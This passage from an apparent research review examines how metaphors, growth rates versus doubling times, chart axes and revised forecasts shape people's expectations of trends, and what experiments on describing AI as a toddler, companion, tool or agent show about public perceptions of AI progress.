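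Participants then rated where the index would close the next day, from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), with 4 meaning no change. They gave separate ratings for what the commentator expected, what the programme's audience would guess and what they expected themselves. To measure how strongly people expected the trend to continue, Morris and colleagues subtracted the average rating after falling days from the average after rising days. A difference of zero would mean that the day's direction did not affect the forecast.

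| Commentary | Own forecast, graph | Own forecast, numbers | Commentator's supposed forecast, graph | Commentator's supposed forecast, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 | 2.51 | 1.58 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| No metaphor | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

Among people who saw the graph, the gap between their own forecasts after rising and falling days was about three times as large with agent metaphors as with object metaphors or no metaphor, which had about the same effect. Those who read agent metaphors gave an average forecast of 4.73 after rising days and 3.22 after falling days, so even they expected fairly small movements. If AI descriptions work in this way, "scores climbed" might raise forecasts, while "engineers pushed scores higher" would have about the same effect as "scores increased".

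Economists generally find that one day's movement in a stock index barely predicts the next day's, so participants had no good reason to expect more continuation after reading "climbed". By contrast, METR's time horizons for AI have risen for years, and a reader who expects them to keep rising may be right. A version of this experiment about AI would have to test whether the wording moves people's forecasts further than the data justify.

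### What readers took the commentator to mean

Morris and colleagues think that readers of the agent metaphors came to see the index as something like a living creature. But the readers may instead have taken "climbed" as a sign that the commentator believed in the trend and adjusted their own forecasts to match, which would be a case of information leakage.

The researchers' own figures fit the second explanation well. Among people who saw the graph, agent metaphors widened the gap in the commentator's supposed forecast by 2.00 points and the gap in people's own forecasts by 1.02. With the wording held constant, each additional point in the first gap was associated with 0.613 points in the second. The indirect effect through the commentator's supposed forecast is therefore 2.00 × 0.613, or about 1.23 points, which is slightly more than the whole effect of 1.02. After the researchers controlled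 for the commentator's supposed forecast, the remaining effect of the metaphor was indistinguishable from zero. However, people who already expected the trend to continue might have assumed that the commentator agreed, so this does not prove that they copied the commentator.

Morris and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that readers who were following the commentator's opinion would do so whether the prices appeared as a graph or as numbers. Only their own explanation predicts a larger effect with graphs, because a graph makes the index look like something moving through space. The effect was larger with graphs, but for people's own forecasts the difference between the formats could easily be due to chance (p > 0.10). The researchers also point out that the metaphor had a significant effect with graphs but not with numbers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because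 a moderate effect can be significant in one group and not in another by chance. Readers shown a row of numbers might also follow the commentator less because they doubt that the commentator had spotted a pattern.

People may therefore be drawing a sound inference from the speaker's choice of verb, but only if commentators' verbs carry information about the next day. Two further studies suggest that the verbs mainly reflect the day just ended. Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of three stock indices from an evening CNBC programme in the first half of 2000. Of these, 569 were agent metaphors, 433 were object metaphors and 452 were plain. The more an index had gained, the larger the share of agent metaphors (a correlation of 0.27) and the smaller the share of object metaphors (−0.33). When Stanford students described charts in their own words, they also used more agent-like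 language for rises than for falls. They did so even when told that the chart showed energy prices during a shortage, so that a rise was bad news.

Lines on charts of AI capability nearly always rise. A writer may use "climbed" or "leapt" to describe the shape of the line, with no opinion about future progress, but a reader may take the verb as a forecast.

The evidence from the forecasting experiment is weak. The paper reports 64 participants, but its statistical tests imply about 108, so each of the six combinations of wording and format had only about 11 or 18 people. The effect on people's own forecasts was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but results like this often fail to replicate, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Morris and colleagues also tested only students. They thought experienced investors might be better at ignoring the literal meaning of a metaphor,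 but cited a study in which investors' humanlike images of a market sector predicted their willingness to invest, even after controlling for their financial assumptions.

Explanations can have a similar effect to metaphors. In a trading game that Morris and colleagues describe, participants who read news stories alongside price changes did worse than those who saw only prices. The news readers bought after rises and sold after falls, apparently because knowing a cause for the change made it seem likely to last. Later experiments found the same with rumours. A journalist who reports a rise in AI test scores together with news of a larger data centre may make the rise seem more likely to last, whatever verb she chooses.

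Some agent metaphors might discourage people from expecting a trend to continue. Morris and colleagues suggest that "the Nasdaq finally reached its 3000 target" implies a completed goal, after which the climber can rest. "AI has matured" and "AI has reached human level" may work the same way. Growth doesn't fit neatly into either of their main categories, because a plant's growth comes from within but the plant isn't trying to achieve anything. This experiment doesn't show whether readers would treat "grew" more like "climbed" or more like "was pushed".

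### Underestimating steady percentage growth

People may also misjudge a trend by treating exponential growth as linear. Suppose an AI model has a time horizon of one hour, which doubles every four months and so reaches 64 hours after two years. Someone who sees it rise by one hour in the first four months, and assumes it will keep rising at that rate, will expect seven hours.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Wagenaar and Sagaria published an influential experiment on it in 1975. In one task, participants had to extend a series of numbers that grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) every year. The correct value for the tenth year was e^10, or about 22,000, and nine out of ten participants gave an answer less than half that.

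A later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarises the pattern in a formula. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. In other words, they apply at most about a fifth of the true exponent. For a series that doubles at each step, a fifth of the exponent gives a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so they would add 15 per cent each time when they should add 100. The table applies this to the AI example, starting from the first doubling.

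| Months | Doubling every four months | Straight line through the first gain | A fifth of the exponent after the first gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 7 hours | 4 hours |

The last column is only an illustration, because β varied with how the researchers presented the series. But it shows that people's forecasts can be even worse than a straight-line extrapolation. The paper's title states that giving people more points from the series doesn't help, so a longer record of AI progress may not correct the bias by itself.

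Inverting the series so that it decreases helps more. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors with decreasing numbers, both in figures and in graphs, and about a quarter of them extended the numbers correctly. AI progress can be presented in the same way. If a system needs a person's help about once per horizon, a 64-hour job requires help 64 times when the horizon is one hour, 32 times when it is two hours, and so on down to once when it is 64 hours. These experiments suggest that people would find this series easier to extend than the doubling horizons, although both describe the same progress.

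Too low a forecast isn't always a mistake. Harvey and Reimers discuss why people often flatten the trends they extend. In a typical experiment, participants see many series, some steep and some shallow, and can't be sure how steep any one of them is. If they can estimate only the average steepness, they make the smallest errors by forecasting from it, which means predicting too little for the steepest series. People looking at AI data have another reason for caution, because real-world growth eventually slows. To show that people misjudge the arithmetic itself, researchers have to tell participants the growth rate and that it will continue.

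### Growth rates, doubling times and dates

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele tested two ways of describing the same growth during the first wave of COVID-19. On 25 and 26 March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were closed, they gave 459 students at Swiss universities a description of a country with 974 infections. Some students read that infections grew by 26 per cent a day, and others that they doubled every three days. These are equivalence frames because they describe the same growth rate, apart from rounding (1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is 2.0). The researchers asked the students to estimate, without using a calculator, how many people would have caught the disease after 30 days. Thirty days contain ten doublings, so the right answer is 974 × 1,024, or about a million.

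The median answer was 15,000 with the growth rate and 256,000 with the doubling time. The share who answered too low fell from 90 per cent with the growth rate to 67 per cent with the doubling time, which gives people a simple operation to repeat. Adding 26 per cent of the original 974 every day would give about 8,600, so the median answer with the growth rate was far closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct answer.

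Other students had to say how long it would take to reach a million infections. The correct answer is 30 days, which was the median answer with both the growth rate and the doubling time. When given the growth rate, 42 per cent thought it would take longer, compared with 21 per cent when given the doubling time. Schonger and Sele counted only errors in one direction as bias, so these figures don't mean that most people answered accurately. If everyone guessed at random around the right answer, half of them would count as biased. But the systematic underestimate did disappear when students answered in days.

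The advantage of doubling times was smaller when the question was about policy. Handwashing and social distancing would slow growth to 9 per cent a day, or one doubling every eight days, and so prevent about 985,000 infections in the first month. This benefit was underestimated by 94 per cent of students with growth rates and 87 per cent with doubling times, a difference that could be due to chance. The median estimate was 8,600 with growth rates and 82,000 with doubling times, still less than a tenth of the true figure. When students estimated how much time the measures would gain, the median was 60 days with growth rates and 50 days, the correct answer, with doubling times.

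Knowing about the bias didn't protect people from it. Of the students who estimated the number of infections, 83 per cent of those who saw growth rates and 91 per cent of those who saw doubling times believed that other participants had answered too low, but most of them had also answered too low themselves. Schonger and Sele add that teaching people about exponential growth has reduced the bias in some studies and made almost no difference in others. The bias may also affect expectations about other subjects. *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020) found that people who underestimated future cases tended to be more optimistic about the economy and to invest more in a risky asset, though this correlation doesn't show that the bias was the cause.

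A journalist can describe the AI model in the earlier example as doubling its task length every four months, increasing it by 19 per cent a month or increasing it eightfold a year. The Swiss results suggest that "19 per cent a month" would produce the lowest forecasts, and that readers would forecast more accurately if asked when the length will reach 64 hours than if asked how long it will be in two years. Surveys of AI experts also sometimes ask for a date and sometimes fix one, although their questions are about probabilities. Schonger and Sele gave students a growth rate as fact and asked them to continue it. They did not test whether doubling times make people more likely to believe that growth will continue, and for AI that belief could matter more than the arithmetic.

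### Linear and logarithmic axes

The choice of axis can also change how the same growth looks on a chart. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as high as the step from 63 to 64. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals stays near the bottom for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as high as the step from 32 to 64, and the same quantity forms a straight line. Growth that reminds a reader of an explosion on the linear chart could therefore look like a steady climb on the logarithmic one.

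Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths from mid-February to 18 April 2020. About half saw a linear axis and the rest a logarithmic one. When asked which of two periods in early April had the larger increase in deaths, 84 per cent of the linear group answered correctly, but only 41 per cent of the logarithmic group did. Guessing would have produced about 50 per cent, so the logarithmic graph must have misled people. On such a graph, a rise from 1,000 to 3,000 takes up more height than a rise from 3,000 to 7,000, although the second is twice as large. For an invented disease, which people knew about only from the study, the reported results imply that 92 per cent answered correctly with the linear axis and 10 per cent with the logarithmic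 one.

Participants also predicted total deaths for the following week, starting from 39,014. The average prediction was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the logarithmic group, and the actual figure was 54,256. Both groups therefore predicted too many deaths, the opposite of exponential growth bias, and the logarithmic axis made the error larger. Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) complains that the researchers biased the result by starting the logarithmic axis at 0.1. The objection is fair, because the extra space at the bottom flattens the rest of the curve, but it can hardly explain why so many people misread which increase was larger.

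Other experiments disagree on how a logarithmic axis affects forecasts. In *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, Ryan and Evers also found that people predicted growth less accurately with a logarithmic axis. Education reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. In the German-language paper *Antizipation von Verläufen exponentiellen Wachstums*, researchers at the University of Salzburg found instead that people underestimated growth most when the axis was linear. With a logarithmic axis, their estimates were much more accurate, and on target for growth rates of around 31 per cent.

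The shape of the data may explain some of this disagreement. By mid-April, American deaths were no longer growing by a constant percentage, so a reader who extended the earlier part of the line would predict too many, although the same method would work for a truly exponential series. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots and found that they extended linear ones precisely and with little bias. A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line. The type of question also matters. In an experiment, students of the humanities and the formal sciences made errors with the logarithmic axis when describing the graph and with the linear axis when predicting what came next.

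A linear chart of AI time horizons would therefore probably give readers a better idea of how large the latest gains are, while a logarithmic chart would help them see what would follow if the growth rate held. Neither chart indicates whether the rate will hold, and the American results show how a logarithmic axis can exaggerate a trend that has begun to slow.

The evidence that axes change people's policy views is weaker. Romano and colleagues report that the linear group worried more about the health crisis and wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed for longer, but was less supportive of closing them in the first place and less willing to wear masks. These effects depend on the statistical adjustments. In a plain comparison of the two groups, no difference in policy views was close to significant, and the difference in worry narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). The adjusted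 analysis controls for whether people understood the graph and how many deaths they predicted, but the axis had influenced both. Controlling for something the treatment changed can create differences between groups that were equal to begin with.

The plain comparison agrees with an experiment on about 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020, in which the choice of axis had no effect on attitudes. Ryan and Evers, however, found that people who saw a logarithmic axis thought COVID-19 was less dangerous and were less supportive of measures against it. People could already hear about the pandemic from many sources, so a single graph may have had little effect on their views. Most people know much less about AI time horizons, so a chart could influence them more, but none of these experiments tested that.

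### Forecasts that have already moved

People can also see a trend in how a forecast changes. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, told 62 students in Oslo about a fictional climate scientist who now expected the sea to rise by 40 centimetres by 2100. Half read that she had previously predicted 20 centimetres, and half that she had predicted 60. All the students then guessed what she would predict in ten years' time. The average guess was 50 centimetres when her earlier forecast was lower and 37 when it was higher.

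Students also expected changes in probability to continue. When the scientist had raised the probability of a 3°C temperature increase from 60 to 70 per cent, they expected her next figure to be 75 per cent. When she had lowered it from 80 to 70, they expected 62. Only 16 per cent of the guesses in this study matched her latest forecast. In another of the five studies, participants read about earthquake risk in invented cities. The estimate for one city had risen from 20 to 35 per cent, and the estimate for another had fallen from 60 to 45. People expected the next estimate for each to be around 40 per cent, so the direction of the change largely cancelled out the 10-point difference between the current estimates.

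Hohle and Teigen argue that the latest forecast is usually the best guess of the next one, because a competent forecaster has already used everything she knows. If she gives an event a 70 per cent chance and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to move her to 80 or to 60, the average is 70 and her forecast is consistent. If she thought 80 was three times as likely as 60, the average would be 75, and she should say 75 now. A reader who expects her next forecast to be higher is therefore claiming to know something she has overlooked.

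Readers have reason to expect this. Human forecasters often change their minds too slowly, so one upward revision may well lead to another. To check whether participants were allowing for this, Hohle and Teigen told some of 243 Americans that a computer model had produced the forecasts. The effect was much the same, with 68 per cent expecting the computer's forecasts to keep moving in the same direction, against 73 per cent for a human scientist's. They suggest that people may confuse a change in the forecast with a change in the world, as though the sea itself had risen from 20 to 40 centimetres. They also acknowledge that participants may have assumed the earlier forecast was relevant because the questionnaire mentioned it. Their follow-up, *When probabilities change* (2019), found that the effect persisted when people thought about reasons for the forecast.

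None of these studies concerned AI, but news about AI timelines often has the same form. Suppose two forecasters both expect machines to be able to do every job by 2035. One had previously said 2045 and the other 2030. If readers respond as Hohle and Teigen's participants did, those who hear about the first forecaster will expect her next date to be earlier than 2035, and those who hear about the second will expect a later one. An article saying that experts have brought their dates forward could thus lead readers to expect AI to arrive sooner than the new dates. Readers might also conclude that AI progress has accelerated, although the experts may only have corrected an old mistake.

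Prior beliefs would probably influence this response. In the climate studies, people who believed more strongly in human-caused climate change usually gave higher forecasts when the expert's estimates had been rising, but the pattern was less consistent when the estimates had been falling. Someone who already expects rapid AI progress might similarly treat a revision to an earlier date as the start of a trend and dismiss a revision to a later one as a temporary correction. Expecting further revisions would be reasonable if AI forecasters had repeatedly revised their forecasts in one direction, rather than just once, because that would suggest that they react too slowly.

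## Experiments on how AI systems are described to the public

No published experiment seems to have tested whether describing AI as growing, rather than emerging, maturing or evolving, changes how capable people expect it to become. Researchers have varied other words for AI, mostly by making a system sound more or less like a person, and have usually asked about trust, blame or what the system is like now. These experiments still show which beliefs about AI a description can change and which it leaves unchanged.

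### A chatbot of different ages

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing maturation language, because its descriptions of a chatbot implied different ages. The researchers told four groups of American adults that a travel-booking bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A fifth group read no such description. Participants rated how usable they expected the bot to be, planned a holiday with it by text chat and then rated it again. One of five customer-support workers played the bot without knowing which description the participant had read. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were chatting with a person, which left 140 participants.

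The two young characters lowered expectations. Before the chat, people who had read about a toddler or a teenager rated the bot's usability at 2.41 out of 5 on average, against 3.10 for the executive or professional and 2.99 for no description. After the chat, the order reversed, and people rated the young characters at 4.02 and the executive or professional at 3.58. They were also more willing to keep using the supposed toddler or teenager (4.25 against 3.42). Khadpe and colleagues think people judged the bot against their expectations, so they were pleasantly surprised when a supposed toddler could find flights and hotels.

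A second experiment compared five descriptions of the bot (toddler, middle schooler, young student, recent graduate and trained professional), with about 20 people for each. Willingness to keep using the bot was highest for the toddler (4.42) and lowest for the professional (3.35), but only the toddler differed reliably from any of the others. In a third experiment, 80 people read a description without using the bot, and the preference was reversed. Their interest in trying it averaged 1.63 for the toddler and 3.35 for the professional.

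Participants were asked only about the bot as it was that day, not how good it would be a year later. The labels "toddler" and "professional" differ most in what they imply about future improvement, because people expect a toddler to develop much more. Khadpe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a bot could introduce itself as a trainee and tell users that it will evolve into a full professional. That would come close to the way people talk about AI maturing.

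It is also doubtful that this was a framing effect in the strict sense. "Modeled after a toddler" is a claim about the bot's design, and participants had little else to go on, so it was sensible for them to expect less of it. "AI is in its infancy" is a much vaguer claim, and readers usually meet it alongside other information.

### Human-like words with the same facts

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, took more care to keep the facts constant. Anthropomorphic language attributes human capacities to a system, as in "the model thinks" or "the model decides". The researchers made two versions of extracts from published articles about large language models or about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version, or "the mechanisms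 behind them" in the other.

Between January and May 2026, 900 people in the United States without a computer science background read seven or eight pages each and answered questions before and afterwards. The researchers kept the 815 who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. They measured 13 outcomes, including participants' views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, how much safety testing can achieve and whether AI is good for society.

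Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can support the conclusion that wording had no effect. The researchers counted a factor above 3 as moderate evidence. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2, and was inconclusive on the other. For the language model articles alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six.

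How small an effect these figures rule out depends on what the researchers compared "no effect" with. Their alternative was a spread of possible effects centred on zero. On the yes-or-no questions its standard deviation, τ, was 12.5 percentage points. If the two versions of a text produce exactly the same average change, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

√(1 + τ² ÷ s²)

where s is the standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the result. One question asked whether people would rather have an AI system than a human doctor manage their treatment in 10 to 20 years. The two language model texts produced no difference, and the Bayes factor was 6.7, which implies a standard error of about 1.9 points. A true effect of 3 points in either direction would fit that result perfectly well. The experiment is good evidence against large effects, and Hou and colleagues say themselves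 that smaller ones could exist and could matter across a large population.

Hou and colleagues also asked whether, in 10 to 20 years, AI systems would be as good as or better than human doctors at managing treatment, and as good as or better than teachers at educating children. These two questions come closest to asking about trajectory. Among people who read the anthropomorphic text about language models, the share who thought AI would at least match teachers rose from 30 to 34 per cent. It fell by about one point among people who read the plainer text. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect was 1.6, which is inconclusive, and an ordinary test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). The study made 26 comparisons of this kind, 13 for each technology, so about one result this strong would be expected by chance. There was no such difference for the texts about recommendation systems, and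 the results for doctors were inconclusive for both technologies.

To check whether reading could change people's minds in one sitting, the researchers gave 97 of the 815 participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI instead. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and less confident in safety testing. But their answers about AI replacing human workers, taken together, did not change (the Bayes factor for no change was 7.0), even though one article described rapid and unpredictable progress. The check therefore showed that several pages of reading can change opinions about whether AI is good or safe, but not that it can change forecasts of what AI will be able to do. This makes the lack of an effect on those forecasts harder to interpret.

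The experiment also did not vary the ideas behind "grown" and "emergent". Both versions of the language model text stated that nobody fully understands these systems, and described how researchers discovered an effect called grokking by accident when they left a model training for much longer than intended. A reader of either version could have concluded that AI develops in ways its makers don't foresee.

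### Machines, tools and companions

Other researchers have found clearer effects by changing more than a few phrases. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes long. All three had the same introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn from data. The rest of the first video explained how the models produce text, the second explained which tasks they suit as tools, and the third described them as possible companions with intentions of their own. In November 2024, the researchers assigned 470 American adults to watch one of the videos or none, then asked them to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

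People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as feeling tired. The video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers left those out, so viewers were inferring capacities from "companion" that the video had not mentioned.

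The machine video presented language models as engineered systems, so it resembles the description of AI as something built. It did not noticeably change the capacities people attributed to the models. But its viewers felt more positive about the models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Trust was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). A description can therefore lead people to attribute more of a mind to a system and trust its answers less, which is another reason to measure the two separately.

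In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, and the companion video had much the same effect. Ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen since the previous November, from 5.58 to 5.22 on the items included in both surveys. Over roughly the same period, the time horizon of leading models rose from about 40 minutes to 3 hours, according to Lee's figures. The researchers had screened the two samples slightly differently, so the fall in ratings may not reflect a change in public opinion. But the metaphors Americans chose for AI also made it seem less competent over 2023 and 2024, and people's impressions did not follow the test scores in either case.

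This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People agreed with Theta 74 to 77 per cent of the time whichever video they had watched. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. Its viewers then agreed with 57 per cent of the answers, compared with 62 per cent across all participants. Using Theta also weakened the effect of the companion video. Its viewers rated the cognitive capacities of language models lower if they had worked with Theta first than if they had only seen the video (5.41 against 5.83). Using a system that makes mistakes, even for a few minutes, seems to correct some of the impression left by a description.

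### Trust in a product

Inie, Druga and colleagues tested how much anthropomorphic language affects trust in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), two years before they revived McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics". They invented 16 products, such as a language tutor and a skin-diagnosis app, and wrote two short pitches for each, one with anthropomorphic language and one without. The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom, saw pairs of products of the same type, one with each kind of pitch, and chose the one they would trust more.

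When people thought of themselves as the user, they chose the anthropomorphic pitch 2,544 times and the plainer one 2,441 times, or 51 per cent against 49. Chance could easily produce that gap. People chose the anthropomorphic pitch 56 per cent of the time for recommendation systems and personal assistants, but they preferred the plainer one for drones in the first study.

One of the study's four kinds of wording was biological metaphor, such as saying that a system has neurons and synapses. Across the products in this category, participants chose the biological version 601 times and the plain one 642 times, a difference that is also within the range of chance. This result comes closest to testing biological language, but neurons and synapses describe what a system consists of and don't imply that it will get bigger or reach adulthood.

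Asking people to choose between two products can hide an effect of wording. In the first study, about 80 per cent of participants picked a shopping app called Shoppr over its rival, whichever app was described in human-like terms. The description might have made most of them trust Shoppr slightly more or less without changing their choice. If each participant had rated a single product, the researchers could have detected a smaller change.

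Participants' comments show how hard it is to change only the style of a description. One pitch for an email assistant replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". A participant wrote that they would trust the assistant with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that it was AI. Another thought a legal product must be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but the pitch had only left out the term. People also have expectations about the AI label itself. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) mentions a study in which people liked a word puzzle better when they believed AI was adjusting its difficulty, although no AI was involved.

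### Who gets the blame

The sentence "The ability emerged" describes a change without naming anyone who caused it. Psychologists have tested sentences with the same grammar about other topics. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read about a fire at a restaurant table. Readers blamed Mrs Smith more, and thought she should pay more, when the text said she toppled a candle and ignited the tablecloth than when it said "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. Other researchers have since replicated the result.

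In the 2025 study, students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that had given dangerous medical advice. One version described Dr. A.I. as an agent that "made an error when it recommended" a harmful home cure. In the other, it was an instrument, and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100. The researchers kept the answers of 122 students.

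The averages barely differed. The AI received 50 points when described as an agent and 49 as an instrument, while the company received 72 and 69. The researchers still report an effect because their statistical model let the influence of wording vary with experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when it was described as an agent (p = 0.032), but more experienced students did not. The researchers also report that the agent wording reduced the company's responsibility, although the company's plain average was slightly higher with that wording. In a model like theirs, the coefficient for wording alone describes people near the bottom of the experience scale rather than the average student. Half of the students rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100, so the comparison with experienced users relies on a small group.

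Some other evidence suggests that experience makes people less influenced by wording. Factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when a text called it Paul and said it waited "patiently" through the lunch break than when the text called it a UR-5 in idle mode. Technology students in another study did not respond this way, but the two studies used different methods.

The two Dr. A.I. stories also differ in content. The word "error" appears only in the agent version, and the instrument version is the only one that explicitly states that the company created the model. Students could have reacted to either of these differences rather than to the grammar.

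### Telling users what a chatbot wants

A description can also change the conversations people then have with a system. In a 2023 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers introduced a chatbot to some participants as caring, to others as neutral and to others as manipulative. People who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, according to Axios. MIT News reports that 88 per cent believed the positive introduction and 79 per cent the neutral one, but only 44 per cent believed the negative one.

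Half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3 and half to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple hand-written rules. With GPT-3, participants' expectations reinforced themselves. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that people who thought the AI was caring became more positive towards it, and the AI then became more positive too. The opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative. The effect of expectations did not appear with ELIZA, which could not adapt to its users in this way.

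Descriptions of ability could have a similar effect. A person who hears that AI is still a toddler may give it only easy tasks and never discover that it can do harder ones, whereas someone who expects an expert may try the harder ones. This is a guess. In the travel-booking experiment, people used nearly the same words in their chats whichever description they were given, perhaps because they all had the same narrow task.

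Communications researchers also test descriptions of AI to decide which to recommend. The methods supplement to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes group discussions and survey experiments, which followed interviews with members of the public, experts and advocates. The institute aims to produce strategies for shifting public discussion, and claims that its approach also increases people's understanding. Such tests can identify which message moves an audience in the direction advocates want. To learn whether a message makes people's expectations of AI more accurate, researchers would have to compare those expectations with what the systems later do.

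### Why the results differ

The table sets out what the researchers changed and what happened.

| Description of AI | Length | Did the information change too? | What moved | What did not clearly move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler, teenager, executive or professional | One sentence | Yes, about the bot's design | Expected usability, willingness to use it | Words people used in the chat |
| Anthropomorphic or plain articles | 7–8 pages | Very little | Nothing clearly | Forecasts about doctors and teachers, views on control and society |
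| Machine, tool or companion | Video under 5 minutes | Yes, in one part | Mental capacities, trust, confidence | Overall reliance on answers |
| Anthropomorphic or plain product pitches | Under 80 words | A little, where "AI" disappeared | Trust in a few products | Trust overall |
| "Dr. A.I." as agent or instrument | One paragraph | Somewhat | Responsibility, depending on experience | Average responsibility |
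| Caring, neutral or manipulative chatbot | Short statement | Yes, about its motives | Trust, empathy, effectiveness | Reactions to ELIZA |

The size of the effect had very little to do with the length of the text. The longest text, at seven or eight pages, had the least effect, and a single sentence about a toddler had one of the largest. The information people could get from the description seems to matter much more. Effects were clearest where people learned something new about the system, such as its supposed model or motives, and weak or absent where editors changed only the verbs. Seven pages of facts may even have outweighed the effect of the verbs, much as the report on Addison shifted people's views on crime whichever metaphor it contained.

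Some outcomes also follow more directly from the description than others. People can easily infer from the word "companion" that an AI has intentions. The phrase "the model thinks" is much less directly related to whether AI will teach children as well as people do in 15 years, because the answer also depends on schools, laws and what someone believes teaching involves. Growth language may be more directly related to such forecasts, since "growing" itself describes change over time. The null results for anthropomorphic wording are therefore weaker evidence about "grew" and "matured" than they appear to be.

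Some of the disagreement may be nothing more than sample size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

people in each. Hou and colleagues had 175 and 162 people reading the two language model texts, enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 reliably. Asking the same people before and after may have improved on this a little. The average effect of metaphors in political messages is 0.11, so an effect of the usual size could have escaped them. The smaller studies have the opposite problem. With 20 people per description, only a large difference will be significant, and a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect.

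All these experiments measured people's views on the day they read or watched the description. Chen and colleagues found the same effect nine months later, but in different people, so their result does not show how long the effect lasts in any one person. Someone who follows the news may read hundreds of times a year that AI is "growing". Repetition could strengthen a small effect, or make the word so familiar that readers no longer think of plants or children.

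### The missing experiment

A direct test would give all participants the same record of AI progress and vary the sentence that introduces it. METR's measure of task length would suit this better than a test score because it has no maximum. Participants could read, for instance, that the best AI models completed one-hour tasks about half the time in January and four-hour tasks about half the time by December. The introductory sentence should come before the record, since the crime metaphors had no effect when they came at the end of a report.

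| Version | Opening sentence | Predicted difference from the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | AI models can now complete longer tasks than before. | None |
| Growth | AI models' ability to complete long tasks has grown. | Higher forecasts, along a steady path |
| Emergence | An ability to complete long tasks has emerged in AI models. | More expectation of sudden jumps, less certainty |
| Early maturation | AI models are still in their infancy. | Lower estimate of ability now, more improvement later |
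| Late maturation | AI models have matured. | Higher estimate of ability now, less improvement later |
| Evolution | AI models have evolved to complete longer tasks. | Slower progress, with less human control |
| Construction | Engineers have built AI models that complete longer tasks. | More human control and responsibility |

An experiment needs two versions of the maturation wording because "infancy" and "matured" imply opposite predictions about AI's progress. The meaning of a child comparison also depends on which part of childhood people have in mind, as examples that Cheng and colleagues collected from the public show. One person compared AI to a toddler because "it is still very young however it will grow older". Another compared it to a child learning at incredible speed, and a third to a child with a good memory who repeats things "whether it's wrong or right". The first two comparisons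 imply that AI will improve, while the third only describes a fault. Before the main experiment, researchers would need to ask a separate group what each opening sentence brings to mind.

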